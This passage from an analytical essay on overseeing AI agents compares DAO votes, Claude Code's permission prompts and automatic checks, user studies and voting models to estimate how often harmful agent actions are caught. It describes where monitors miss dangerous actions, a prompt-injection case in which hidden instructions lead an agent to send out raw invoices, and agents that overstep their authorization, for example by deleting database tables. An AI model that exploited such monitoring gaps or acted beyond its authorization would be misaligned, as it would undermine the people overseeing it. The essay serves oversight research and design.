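A more serious problem is that the agent has to recognize which proposals are important. The proposal used to attack Tornado Cash closely resembled one that holders had already accepted, so an agent might well have treated it as routine and voted yes without telling its owner. Attackers could also write proposals to mislead the agents. Setting the agent to refer more proposals to its owner would help, but it would bring back the fatigue the agent was supposed to relieve.

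*Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 118 academic papers on AI agents and blockchains. It finds isolated work on AI in governance, but no unified account of the security problems that arise when AI agents vote.

### DAO-AI and the trouble with agreement

*DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI voter on 3,383 proposals from eight DAOs, including Aave, Uniswap, Lido and Arbitrum. The system collected each proposal's text, forum discussion, voting history and market data. It then prompted gpt-4o-mini, a small and now outdated language model, to choose the option best for the DAO's long-term growth.

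Its choice matched the actual outcome 92.5% of the time, compared with 76.6% for the average human who had voted at least five times. It had access to the discussion and the votes cast so far, but without them it still matched 91.7% of outcomes.

| Type of proposal | Number | Humans matching the outcome | AI matching the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two options, calls for a change | 2,553 | 94.3% | 99.1% |
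| Two options, no change | 398 | 61.2% | 63.7% |
| Several options, calls for a change | 360 | 83.3% | 89.1% |
| Several options, no change | 71 | 42.1% | 35.7% |

Weighting the human figures in this table by number of proposals raises their average to 88% and cuts the AI's lead from 16 percentage points to about four. The AI also did best where agreement is easiest. It matched the outcome 54% of the time on 156 contested proposals, where the winning option had at most 60% of the votes.

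Agreement with outcomes is the wrong measure of oversight. Suppose a DAO passes 1,000 proposals, 20 of which are harmful. A program that always votes yes would match every outcome without catching any of the harmful proposals, while a perfect watcher would reject those 20 and match only 98% of outcomes. Capponi and colleagues didn't report how a program that always votes yes would have done on their data, but a 99% match on proposals for change could come from a program that votes yes almost every time.

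They also checked whether token prices rose after the decisions the AI supported. For most types of proposal, they rose about half the time, much as they did after the DAOs' actual decisions. The two sets of decisions were nearly the same, so similar results were to be expected.

A better test would mix known attacks with harmless proposals, hide the outcomes from the model, and count the attacks it catches and the false alarms it raises. The attacks should be recent or altered, because famous ones may be in the model's training data. DAO-AI didn't test whether AI models can catch attacks, so it doesn't show that they are bad at it, and current models may be very good.

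### What became of the early tools

The blog post *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance* reports that several early AI governance services have closed. One, x23.ai, summarized proposals for 29 DAOs and shut down in September 2025. The post attributes the closures more to a lack of paying customers than to bad advice, so they are weak evidence about how well the tools worked. GovGPT is still running. A software firm built it with a one-time grant from Optimism and supports it through its other business.

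Event Horizon received an Arbitrum grant to bring in 2,625 human voters, but attracted only about 10 to 15 per proposal. It then switched to AI agents, which cast 80 to 90 votes per proposal. Arbitrum's members had not agreed to this change, and they let the votes they had lent to Event Horizon expire around September 2025. The blog treats this as effectively the end of the initiative, but the Goverland entry *Rewarding Active Delegates (RAD) Program* shows that Event Horizon's own members still voted on an Arbitrum proposal a few months later.

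### Many watchers, one mistake

The 80 or 90 votes from Event Horizon's agents may not have been independent opinions. If ten AI watchers each catch 80% of harmful payments and make independent mistakes, all ten will miss about one harmful payment in ten million. If they run on the same model with the same instructions, they may all miss the same 20%, so ten watchers would catch no more than one would.

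Copies of the same model probably share some of their mistakes but not all. Suppose one copy catches 80% of harmful payments, 15% get past every copy, and the other misses are random. A second copy raises the detection rate to just under 85%, and the next eight add almost nothing. A second watcher whose mistakes were independent of the first's would raise it to 96%. Adding a different company's model should help, though probably by less than that, because companies train their models on much of the same material.

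A higher veto threshold also protects less against false alarms when the watchers are copies of the same model. If 20 copies misread the payroll in the same way, all 20 will object and block it.

AI watchers can still save people a lot of reading. Suppose a company's agent makes 1,000 payments a month, one of them harmful, and an AI watcher flags 90% of harmful payments and 1% of harmless ones. Employees then receive about 11 flags a month instead of 1,000 notices, few enough that they might read them. About one flag in 12 is for a harmful payment.

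But about once every ten months, the watcher will miss a harmful payment, and employees are very unlikely to find it by spot-checking the roughly 9,900 payments that weren't flagged. They also can't prove in advance that the watcher is reliable. Xia and colleagues point out that engineers can formally verify a simple rule-based program, but not yet a large language model.

That leaves planted tests, which suit software better than people because people get bored and a model can be run on 10,000 of them. Somebody still has to invent new frauds for the tests, read the results, and rerun the tests whenever the model changes. This is much less work than reading every notice but just as easy to neglect, and employees who trust the watcher will have little reason to check whether anyone is testing it.

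## How well people veto the actions of AI agents

AI watchers are worth having if they catch more than the people they replace. A large comparison of the two comes from Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude and sells a programming agent called Claude Code. In manual mode, Claude Code shows a permission prompt and waits for the user to click before it runs a command or changes a file.

This is about the easiest setting for a veto. The agent stops unless the overseer approves, the overseer is already at the screen, and one refusal is enough. The veto can therefore fail only if the overseer reads or judges the action badly.

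Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone proves little, since most commands are harmless and a perfect overseer might approve even more. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for whole tasks, so they are evidently willing to say no. A plan comes once and in plain language, and Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes overall strategy as the level at which users most want to exercise judgment. However, users often reject a plan just because they want the work done differently, so the 39% doesn't measure how well they detect harmful plans. Reviewing a plan also can't catch a harmful step that the agent adds later.

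Many users have partly or wholly given up the veto. Anthropic found that 62% had at some point bypassed all permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving rather than trust.

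*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of the 105, the actions were approved automatically, often because users would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, including some of the same cases, the prompt showed the command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

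### One dangerous command

To measure the detection rate, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked on code in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

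Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions. Auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The share that auto mode blocked did not change with the length of the session.

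With so many testers, chance could shift the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. Whether the figure applies elsewhere is much less certain. The testers had none of their own projects at risk, and developers who did might be more careful. On the other hand, the bad commands were blatant, and people usually try harder when they know someone is evaluating them. The experiment also covered only one kind of decision, a quick yes or no to a line of code. Fatigue may not explain all of the decline within sessions, since the testers who reached 50 prompts could be the ones who click quickly.

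Testers refused six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, or 5%, compared with 15% of those it blocked. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone. The commands that auto mode missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too, so adding a human reviewer after an automatic check may help less than expected from the human's overall detection rate.

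### Automatic review outside the experiment

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that nobody had explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

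These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 200 manual sessions and 600 automatic ones. The percentages would then imply about 13 seriously harmful manual sessions and 14 automatic ones, so automatic mode would have no advantage. Users also chose their own mode, and people working on live systems may prefer manual approval because they have more to lose. The sample included only accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

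The automatic check did worse in an earlier test, described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%. The check also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but was wrong about what the user had authorized. Someone who asks the agent to "clean up" a code submission hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Human overseers usually read the agent's explanations, but the check receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions, so the agent can't persuade it to approve something.

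Anthropic concedes that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backward for someone who already reviews every action carefully. It still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems. Even so, it made auto mode the default for most Claude Code plans in August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps.

Willison (2026), an independent developer, agrees in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that automatic review is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. But he notes that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. One of those claims, based on a test run by an outside firm, is that none of 720 attempts to hijack three Claude models with hidden instructions succeeded in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded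 even without auto mode, so the test is stronger evidence about the models than about automatic review.

### From approving to interrupting

People can also let an agent work and step in when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users do this more as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupt rises from 5% to about 9%, where a turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop.

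Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy rather than a loss of oversight, which is plausible, but the reasons for interrupting have little to do with danger. The most common are supplying missing context or corrections (32%) and stopping an agent that is slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Unlike a record of approvals, an interruption shows that somebody was watching, but most of these interruptions would have happened even if agents never did any harm. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, where an agent needs more correction.

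Interrupting an agent works like an objection window that lasts only as long as the action takes. The median turn is about 45 seconds, so a user who steps away for a few minutes may miss several. This matters little when the work can be undone, and Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agent actions through its API were irreversible. Requiring approval beforehand is still worthwhile for those actions.

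An agent can help by stopping to ask the user. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. But an agent that fails to identify an action as harmful won't stop to ask about it.

### When people refuse more often

In experiments outside Anthropic, people caught a larger share of unsafe actions but still missed many. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 actions each, half of them unsafe. In one example, the user has told an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and it then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, so the request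 looks fine to anyone who doesn't know what is in the file.

Each volunteer used one of four screens. People who saw an ordinary prompt approved 55% of the unsafe actions. Adding the exact details of the action cut this to 43%, and adding the user's original instructions with a full log cut it to 33%. The fourth screen had the same facts as the log but stated the combined consequence in a sentence, which cut it to 24%. The drop from 33% to 24% could be chance, because each screen had only 20 users. People using the better screens also took longer, a median of 33 to 39 seconds per decision instead of 16, and approved slightly fewer of the safe actions.

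*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which people blocked fewer overreaching actions when they wrote rules in advance. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to decide on every action blocked 60% of the seven. Others first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They picked "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions the assistant asked about. They blocked only 40% of the seven overall. Participants felt highly in control under every system.

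Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. The overreach that participants approved most often was calling the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome. Assignment to groups was also only partly random, because Yan recruited extra participants for the rule-writing group alone.

A third group in that experiment had an AI model that approved some actions itself and referred ten to people, including all seven overreaching ones. People had fewer prompts to review, and a larger share were worth reading, yet they approved 46% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40% when they saw everything. Filtering may save people time without making them stricter. Perhaps they assumed that the model had removed anything very bad.

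Overseers can also miss problems while feeling sure that they haven't. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers use an agent whose code sometimes passed the basic tests despite being faulty. The researchers had warned them that passing didn't guarantee correctness. The programmers fixed 28 of 71 such faults. In 34 of the 43 cases they left unfixed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

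Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden faults and beginners fixed 17%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Programmers spent nearly twice as long on tasks where they found the fault (10.8 minutes, against 5.8 when they missed it).

A visible failure made people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Programmers who had just seen the agent's code fail its tests fixed the hidden fault in the next task in 12 of 24 cases. When the agent completed one task correctly in between, they fixed it in one of 11. The samples are small and the tasks differed in difficulty, but attention also faded quickly after the warning at Build Finance.

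| Study | Overseers | Harmful or faulty work | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One dangerous command per session | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers | Hidden faults in a third of tasks | 39% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 20 volunteers | Half of requests | 45% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 people outside software | 7 of 18 actions | 60% |
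| Hossain and colleagues, consequence stated | 20 volunteers | Half of requests | 76% |

Another experiment, *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), suggests that supervision can improve on people's usual behavior. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for manipulative website designs when they were supervising an agent. They often ended the task when the agent did something unexpected. But eight of them described switching between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and they often missed actions as a result.

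A refusal may not be enough to enforce a limit, either. After one practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, the agent tried another approach, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit.

### Why people miss rare things

People did worst in Anthropic's experiment, which also had the rarest dangerous commands. People who search images also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which making targets rarer raised the miss rate from 10% to between 30% and 40%. In a simulated baggage search described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. The effect also appears in radiologists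 and airport screeners, and training doesn't remove it.

According to Caruso and colleagues, people start to demand more evidence before reporting a target, but mostly don't become worse at telling targets from other things. Suppose harmless commands have an average suspiciousness of 0 and harmful ones an average of 2, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. An overseer who objects to anything above 1 misses 16% of harmful commands and objects to 16% of harmless ones. An equally perceptive overseer who objects only above 1.75 misses 40% of harmful commands and objects to 4% of harmless ones.

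Moving the threshold can even be sensible. If a share *r* of commands is harmful and the two averages are *d* apart, the threshold that produces the fewest mistakes in total is

*t* = *d*/2 + ln((1 − *r*)/*r*)/*d*

When half of all commands are harmful, the threshold *t* is 1. When 1% are harmful, *t* rises to 3.3, and an overseer who uses it misses 90% of the harmful commands. This calculation wrongly counts all mistakes equally. If letting a harmful command through is 100 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the best threshold returns to about 1. The overseer would then block 16% of harmless commands, which few users would tolerate.

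Boredom may also matter. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people look for a T among L shapes in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for one group and 50% for the other. The researchers regularly asked participants whether their minds had wandered. The group with the rare target missed it more often, and in most analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the difference.

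Shorter sessions should help people whose minds wander, while people who have become too reluctant to object need to expect more targets. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, made people more willing to report targets later. But *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that this also increased false alarms. Ordinary feedback can make the reluctance worse, because hearing "correct" after hundreds of empty images teaches people to expect no targets. Planted tests make harmful items a larger share of what overseers see, so they could work like the bursts.

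This evidence all comes from people searching images, and reading a command is a different task. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment fits either explanation. To test the effect directly, researchers would have to vary only how often dangerous prompts appear. The closest comparison above is Yan's, in which filtering raised the share of overreaching actions from 39% to 70% of prompts without making people refuse more. An ordinary user of an AI agent would see a far lower share than either.

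### Trusting a system that is usually right

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestions even when they are wrong. Unlike the low-prevalence effect, it depends on whose work people are checking. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* reports an experiment in which a mock AI system drew boxes around letters it identified as targets. As the system became more accurate, people did better overall, but they were more likely to accept a box around the wrong letter.

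A better agent can therefore be safer even if it makes its overseer less effective. If 5% of an agent's payments are wrong and the overseer catches 60% of those, 2% of all payments go out wrong. If a new version gets 1% wrong and the overseer now catches 20% of those, 0.8% go out wrong. The remaining danger is that the overseer will have stopped checking by the time the agent makes a rare, very expensive error.

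*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that long use of AI systems erodes the skills that overseers need. It draws on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in 1983 that operators of automated systems get less practice at the work they must take over when something fails. It is a position paper and reports no new experiment, but its argument fits the finding that skilled programmers caught more of the hidden faults. If reviewing agents' code gradually replaces writing it, fewer people will develop that skill. The paper recommends rotating overseers and making sure they keep practicing the underlying work.

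### What European law expects of an overseer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or reverse its decisions, and stop it with a button or something similar. They must also remain aware of automation bias. A separate article requires organizations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

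These duties cover most steps of a veto, but Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate. Anthropic's testers could read every command and stop it with one click, but 86% of them approved a dangerous one. A regulator might reasonably call such oversight ineffective, but would need test results to show it. Mitchell and colleagues similarly complain that governance frameworks list what overseers must do but include little about whether people can realistically do it.

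Knowing about automation bias may not be enough to overcome it. Dissanayake and colleagues showed programmers the results of their first three tasks, including the faults they had missed. In the next three tasks, the programmers still fixed only 51% of the hidden faults, up from 28%, and practice may explain part of that gain. Their confidence hardly changed.

Article 14 is stricter about identifying people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions for policing and border control, nobody may act on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it. If each person independently rejects 60% of wrong matches, requiring both to confirm cuts the share that gets through from 40% to 16%. The benefit shrinks if both rely on the same misleading score.

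As adopted in 2024, the Act was to apply these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A programming assistant, or an agent that pays a company's suppliers, would probably not count as high-risk, and the company that deploys one mostly decides how closely people watch it.

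## How far the evidence carries over to AI agents

The DAO record shows how often people take part in decisions, while the experiments with AI agents show how well people judge decisions put in front of them. Most token holders never vote, and the people in the experiments often judged wrongly. To estimate how often a group of part-time overseers would stop a harmful action, we need to know both how often they look and how well they judge. DAO turnout is only a rough guide to how often they would look, because some differences between token holders and overseers would make the estimate too high and others would make it too low.

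### Volunteers and employees

Token holders have no duty to vote. Most own little, and many bought their tokens hoping to resell them, so a proposal that would take two years to bring returns may not interest them. An overseer may be paid to watch an agent and have to explain a bad payment to a manager, which should make overseers check more often than token holders do. Some overseers already spend much of the working week with their agents. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users average 20 hours a week with it.

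Pay and skill may do less to help overseers notice problems. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites research in which both experts and novices checked automated systems too rarely. Anthropic's paid professional testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. But nobody had told them to look for dangerous commands, and an overseer who knew to look for them would probably do better.

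### What small shareholders do

Shareholders are a useful outside check because they also vote in proportion to what they own, and researchers can separate small investors from professionals. *Retail Shareholder Participation in the Proxy Process* (Brav, Cain and Zytnick, 2021) analyzes 17,937 US company meetings between 2015 and 2017. It uses records from Broadridge, which sends out ballots and collects votes, covering 46 million accounts of retail investors, people who invest for themselves.

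These retail investors voted 32% of their shares, but only 11% of accounts took part in the average meeting. In three years, 7 million of the 46 million accounts voted at least once. Across all investors, including institutions such as pension and mutual funds, turnout was 79% of shares. *Data and Insights on Corporate Governance Developments*, by Tae, Callan and Donowitz, reports that retail investors voted 28% of their shares in 2025, the lowest level in nine years, while institutions voted 76.6%.

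Low participation is not unique to crypto. Balietti and colleagues quoted turnout of 70 to 80% for traditional corporations, but that comes largely from institutions, many of which are effectively obliged to vote. Small shareholders are a fairer comparison for token holders. They vote more than token holders do, but nine in ten of their accounts still cast no vote at any given meeting.

The gap between retail investors and institutions suggests that a duty to vote can raise turnout a lot, which is encouraging for appointed overseers. But voters can meet that duty by relying on someone else's judgment instead of studying each question. When ISS, the most influential firm advising investors on votes, backed a shareholder's proposal, 36% of all votes cast were in favor, compared with 8% when ISS opposed it. Among retail votes, the figures were 17% and 14%. Institutions may follow the advice,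 or ISS may recommend what its clients already want.

Brav and colleagues also tested what makes small holders vote, using a formula from political science:

*U* = *P* × *B* − *C* + *D*

A person votes if *U* is above zero. *P* is the chance that their vote is decisive, *B* is the personal benefit and *C* is the cost, much like *p*, *G* and *c* in the earlier example of the price-data firm. *D*, which has no counterpart in that example, is any satisfaction in voting itself.

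All of these seem to matter. Turnout rose from 3% of accounts in the smallest fifth by value to 15% in the largest. Retail investors cast 46% of their shares on mergers and acquisitions, compared with 31% on proposals in general, so people turn out more when a question is obviously important. But a disguised theft would not have a merger's clear label or press coverage. Among holders of less than a billionth of a company, 2.7% voted even though they had practically no chance of deciding anything. Account holders in counties with higher turnout in the 2016 presidential election also voted more. A sense of duty may explain both findings, and an employer can try to encourage it.

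The effort required to vote had a surprisingly large effect on turnout. When some companies stopped mailing the full voting materials and instead sent a one-page notice pointing to a website, turnout among the affected accounts fell from about 9% to 6%. When companies switched from the notice to the full materials, it rose from about 6% to 10%. The extra effort seems to explain the drop better than the lost information does. People who had voted online the year before kept voting as usual, while participation fell by 45 percentage points among those who had voted by mail or telephone, because the notice no longer let them easily vote that way. An overseer who gets an alert by text message but has to log in to another system to object faces a similar obstacle.

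Voting also seems to be a habit that some people have and others don't. The researchers' model explained only 4% of the variation in who voted, but 79% once it allowed each account its own voting rate in each year. Part of that increase is automatic, since the typical account held shares in only two companies. But if overseers are similar, a 5% average chance that an overseer looks could mean that one in 20 reads everything and the rest read nothing.

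Exxon has found a way to raise shareholder turnout without asking anyone to read more. In its request to set up a new voting program, published by the law firm Davis Polk, Exxon wrote that retail investors held nearly 40% of its shares but voted only a quarter of them, which it attributed to the time voting takes. The program lets them give a standing instruction to vote as the board recommends. By March 2026, more than 100,000 holders with over 3% of all shares had joined, according to Bloomberg Government's *NYC Pension Asks Exxon to Alter ‘Self-Interested’ Voting Program* (2026). If none of them had voted before, this would lift retail turnout from about 25% to 33%. New York City's comptroller objected to "robo-voting" and asked for other options, but the comptroller's proposal won only 23.5% of the vote, according to Bloomberg Government's *Exxon Shareholders Strike Down Changes to Retail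 Voting Program* (2026).

### More decisions, and harder ones to read

The median DAO in Tchuente's data, which end in 2022, voted on seven proposals a quarter, or about one every 13 days. Programmers face permission prompts that require "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions a day, according to Anthropic. The volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment took a median of 16 seconds to decide on an ordinary prompt, and roughly 36 seconds on the more informative screens that helped them refuse more unsafe actions. At those speeds, 100 decisions would take about 27 minutes with ordinary prompts or an hour with the more informative screens, and 1,000 would take about four and a half hours or ten hours. Someone who reviews every proposal in a DAO could not review every prompt from a busy agent, so in this respect DAO turnout overstates how closely people would oversee agents.

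People seem to be less involved in agents' work when the tasks are more complex. Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks, but in 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps increases, and that experienced users, who give agents more freedom, may also set them harder tasks.

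Agents' actions can also be harder to check than proposals. Anyone can inspect a DAO's proposal, and outsiders sometimes do, as when a security firm found the weakness at ENS. Usually only the company sees what its agent is doing, so no outsider will warn of a problem. The command may also look harmless. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two cases in which Claude Code ran exactly the command the user had asked for. In one, a tool for deploying a project also replaced some of its source code with a comment. In the other, a command to update a database also deleted three of its tables. Claude Code's automatic check allowed both commands.

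This problem looks easier to fix than the pace. The system in *Shall We Approve?* runs each command in a sandbox, an isolated copy where it can do no damage, then gives an AI approver a short report of what changed. The median report was 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 for the raw record, and the sandbox added about half a second to each command that went ahead. In the database case, the report showed the deleted tables and the file shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, which was enough for the approver to block the command. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the update.

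The overseer of an AI agent also has the advantage that most agent actions, unlike blockchain transactions, can be undone, so a late objection is often still useful.

The second is that the people who robbed DAOs chose when to attack. The Synthetify attacker spent two months testing whether anyone was watching. An agent that misunderstands an instruction is as likely to do so on a working day as on a holiday. DAO attacks therefore make vetoes look weaker than they would be against honest mistakes. They are a fair guide to what happens if an outsider takes over the agent or if the agent itself tries to avoid its overseers, but they don't show how often either happens, because the record leaves out attacks that nobody noticed.

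### When silence is reasonable

Some token holders abstain because they trust others to know better, and this can be the right choice. Suppose three holders with equal votes want the same outcome. One has studied the proposal and is right 90% of the time, while the other two would be guessing. If all three vote, the majority is right only 70% of the time, so the two do better by leaving the decision to the informed holder. Brav and colleagues discuss models in which uninformed shareholders abstain for this reason.

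DAO turnout therefore exaggerates how much neglect there is. But deferring to an informed person works for a veto only if that person can stop the action alone. If a veto needs two objections and everyone else defers, the action goes ahead despite the informed holder's objection. Overseers of an AI agent who trust a more expert colleague should check that this colleague has enough votes to block an action alone and is reviewing what the agent does.

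### Rules carry over better than percentages

The effect of a default doesn't depend on who is silent or why. Hirst's *Frozen Charters* describes something close to a natural experiment on this. Many US shareholders never tell their brokers how to vote. Until 2012, brokers could vote those shares on changes to a company's charter, and they generally followed management. The New York Stock Exchange then banned this. Silence had usually helped an amendment pass, but after the ban it counted against any amendment that needed a percentage of all eligible votes rather than of votes cast.

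Over the next three years, 63 charter amendments failed despite winning at least 90% of the votes cast. Hirst calculates that 54 of them would have passed under the old rule if shareholders had otherwise voted the same way. At the oil refiner Phillips 66, an amendment failed with more than 98% of votes in favor, because it needed 80% of all shares and the owners of 16% had given no instructions. Hirst estimates that the rule change left 13 to 15% of US companies unable to amend part of their charters. He had helped run a project whose clients pushed for amendments like these, but his arithmetic is easy to follow. These companies are much like the 11 DAOs in Madhwal and colleagues' sample that can't reach their own quorums, although shareholders and token holders have little else in common. A company will have the same problem if blocking an AI agent's action takes more objectors than ever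 read its notices.

Free riding also carries over, though the size of the effect varies. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) cites studies in which people checked an automated system's decisions in a simulated chemical plant. People who shared the job with a partner each checked less than people working alone, and in one study a pair together did not check significantly more than a single person.

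Cymek's own experiments were more encouraging. People searched images for rare targets, either alone or in teams of two who took turns, and the teams found more. If the second person couldn't see the first person's marks, neither put in less effort than someone working alone. If the marks were visible, the second person searched for less time, but the team still found more than one person did. An employer could therefore hide each overseer's verdict from the next. But when several employees receive the same notice at the same time, their situation is more like the one at the chemical plant, where a partner added much less.

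We can't use a turnout percentage as the probability that an overseer will look at an agent's action. The median DAO's turnout of 4.3% is a share of tokens, and one delegate may have cast much of it. It also doesn't measure how many voters read the proposal. Shareholder turnout ranges from 11% to 79% depending on whose votes we count and how. Anthropic estimates that 73% of agents' actions through its API have a human in the loop in some way, but this doesn't measure how often the human reads them. An organization that wants to know how often its own overseers look will have to measure it.

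### The designs side by side

An example shows how much depends on such numbers. Suppose each of 20 overseers has a 5% chance of looking at a given action, which is close to the median DAO's turnout, and refuses 13.6% of the harmful actions they look at, the same rate as Anthropic's testers. Each overseer then has a 0.68% chance of objecting to a harmful action. The earlier formula, which assumes they act independently, gives about a 13% chance that at least one objects and about a two in ten million chance that at least five do.

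Claude Code's users refuse 3% of all prompts, so suppose the overseers also refuse 3% of the harmless actions they see. The other designs need a few more assumptions:

- Under required approval, an action goes ahead only if at least one of the 20 looks at it and approves.
- The guardian is one person who reads 90% of notices and can stop an action alone, but judges no better than the others.
- The spending cap stops half of harmful payments and 5% of legitimate ones, which are invented figures.
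- The automatic check blocks 89% of harmful actions, as in Anthropic's experiment, and 0.4% of harmless ones, as in Anthropic's test on its employees' ordinary work.

| Design | Harmful actions stopped | Legitimate actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Veto, one objector of 20 | 13% | 3% |
| Veto, five objectors of 20 | 0.00002% | Almost none |
| Required approval by any one of 20 | 41% | 37% |
| Guardian | 12% | 2.7% |
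| Spending cap | 50% | 5% |
| Automatic check | 89% | 0.4% |

These inputs come from token votes, a study of paid testers, ordinary use of a coding agent and guesswork. The table shows how sensitive the designs are to our assumptions about the people, and is not a forecast for any real company.

Required approval stops more harm than a veto here almost entirely because unanswered requests are blocked, which is also why it blocks 37% of legitimate work. If the agent waits for a user who is already at the screen, approval stops 13.6% of harmful actions and blocks 3% of harmless ones. The guardian stops about as much harm as 20 people who rarely look. If the guardian caught 76% of harmful actions, as Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did when they saw the consequence spelled out, the share it stops would rise from 12% to 68%.

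The results for the vetoes change even more:

| Each overseer looks | Refuses harmful actions on looking | One objector needed | Five objectors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the time | 13.6% | 13% | 0.00002% |
| 5% of the time | 76% | 54% | 0.08% |
| 50% of the time | 13.6% | 76% | 1% |
| 50% of the time | 76% | Over 99.9% | 93% |

With attentive and capable overseers, the five-objector rule goes from useless to arguably the best design in the comparison, because it stops 93% of harmful actions and blocks only about one harmless action in 100,000. With the same overseers, the one-objector rule would block 26% of harmless actions. A high threshold can therefore work, but only if overseers become both more attentive and better at judging. Improving just one of these leaves the five-objector rule stopping 1% or less of harmful actions. If one overseer reads everything and the other 19 read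 nothing, five objections are impossible however good that person's judgment is.

The automatic check's performance also depends on its inputs. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes second-hand an independent stress test that used deliberately ambiguous requests, such as cleaning up old branches of a project. The check missed 81% of the dangerous actions and blocked 19.8% of the harmless ones, so it stopped both kinds at about the same rate. More than a third of the actions never reached the reviewing model, probably because auto mode lets an agent edit files within a project without review. An AI model did most of the grading, and the test used an older version of Claude, but the result is still a reason not to rely on the 89% figure when instructions are vague.

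A wrongly blocked action also does less harm under some designs than others. A payment that nobody has approved waits, but when auto mode blocks an action, Claude Code usually finds a safer way to do the task or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it goes back to manual approval.

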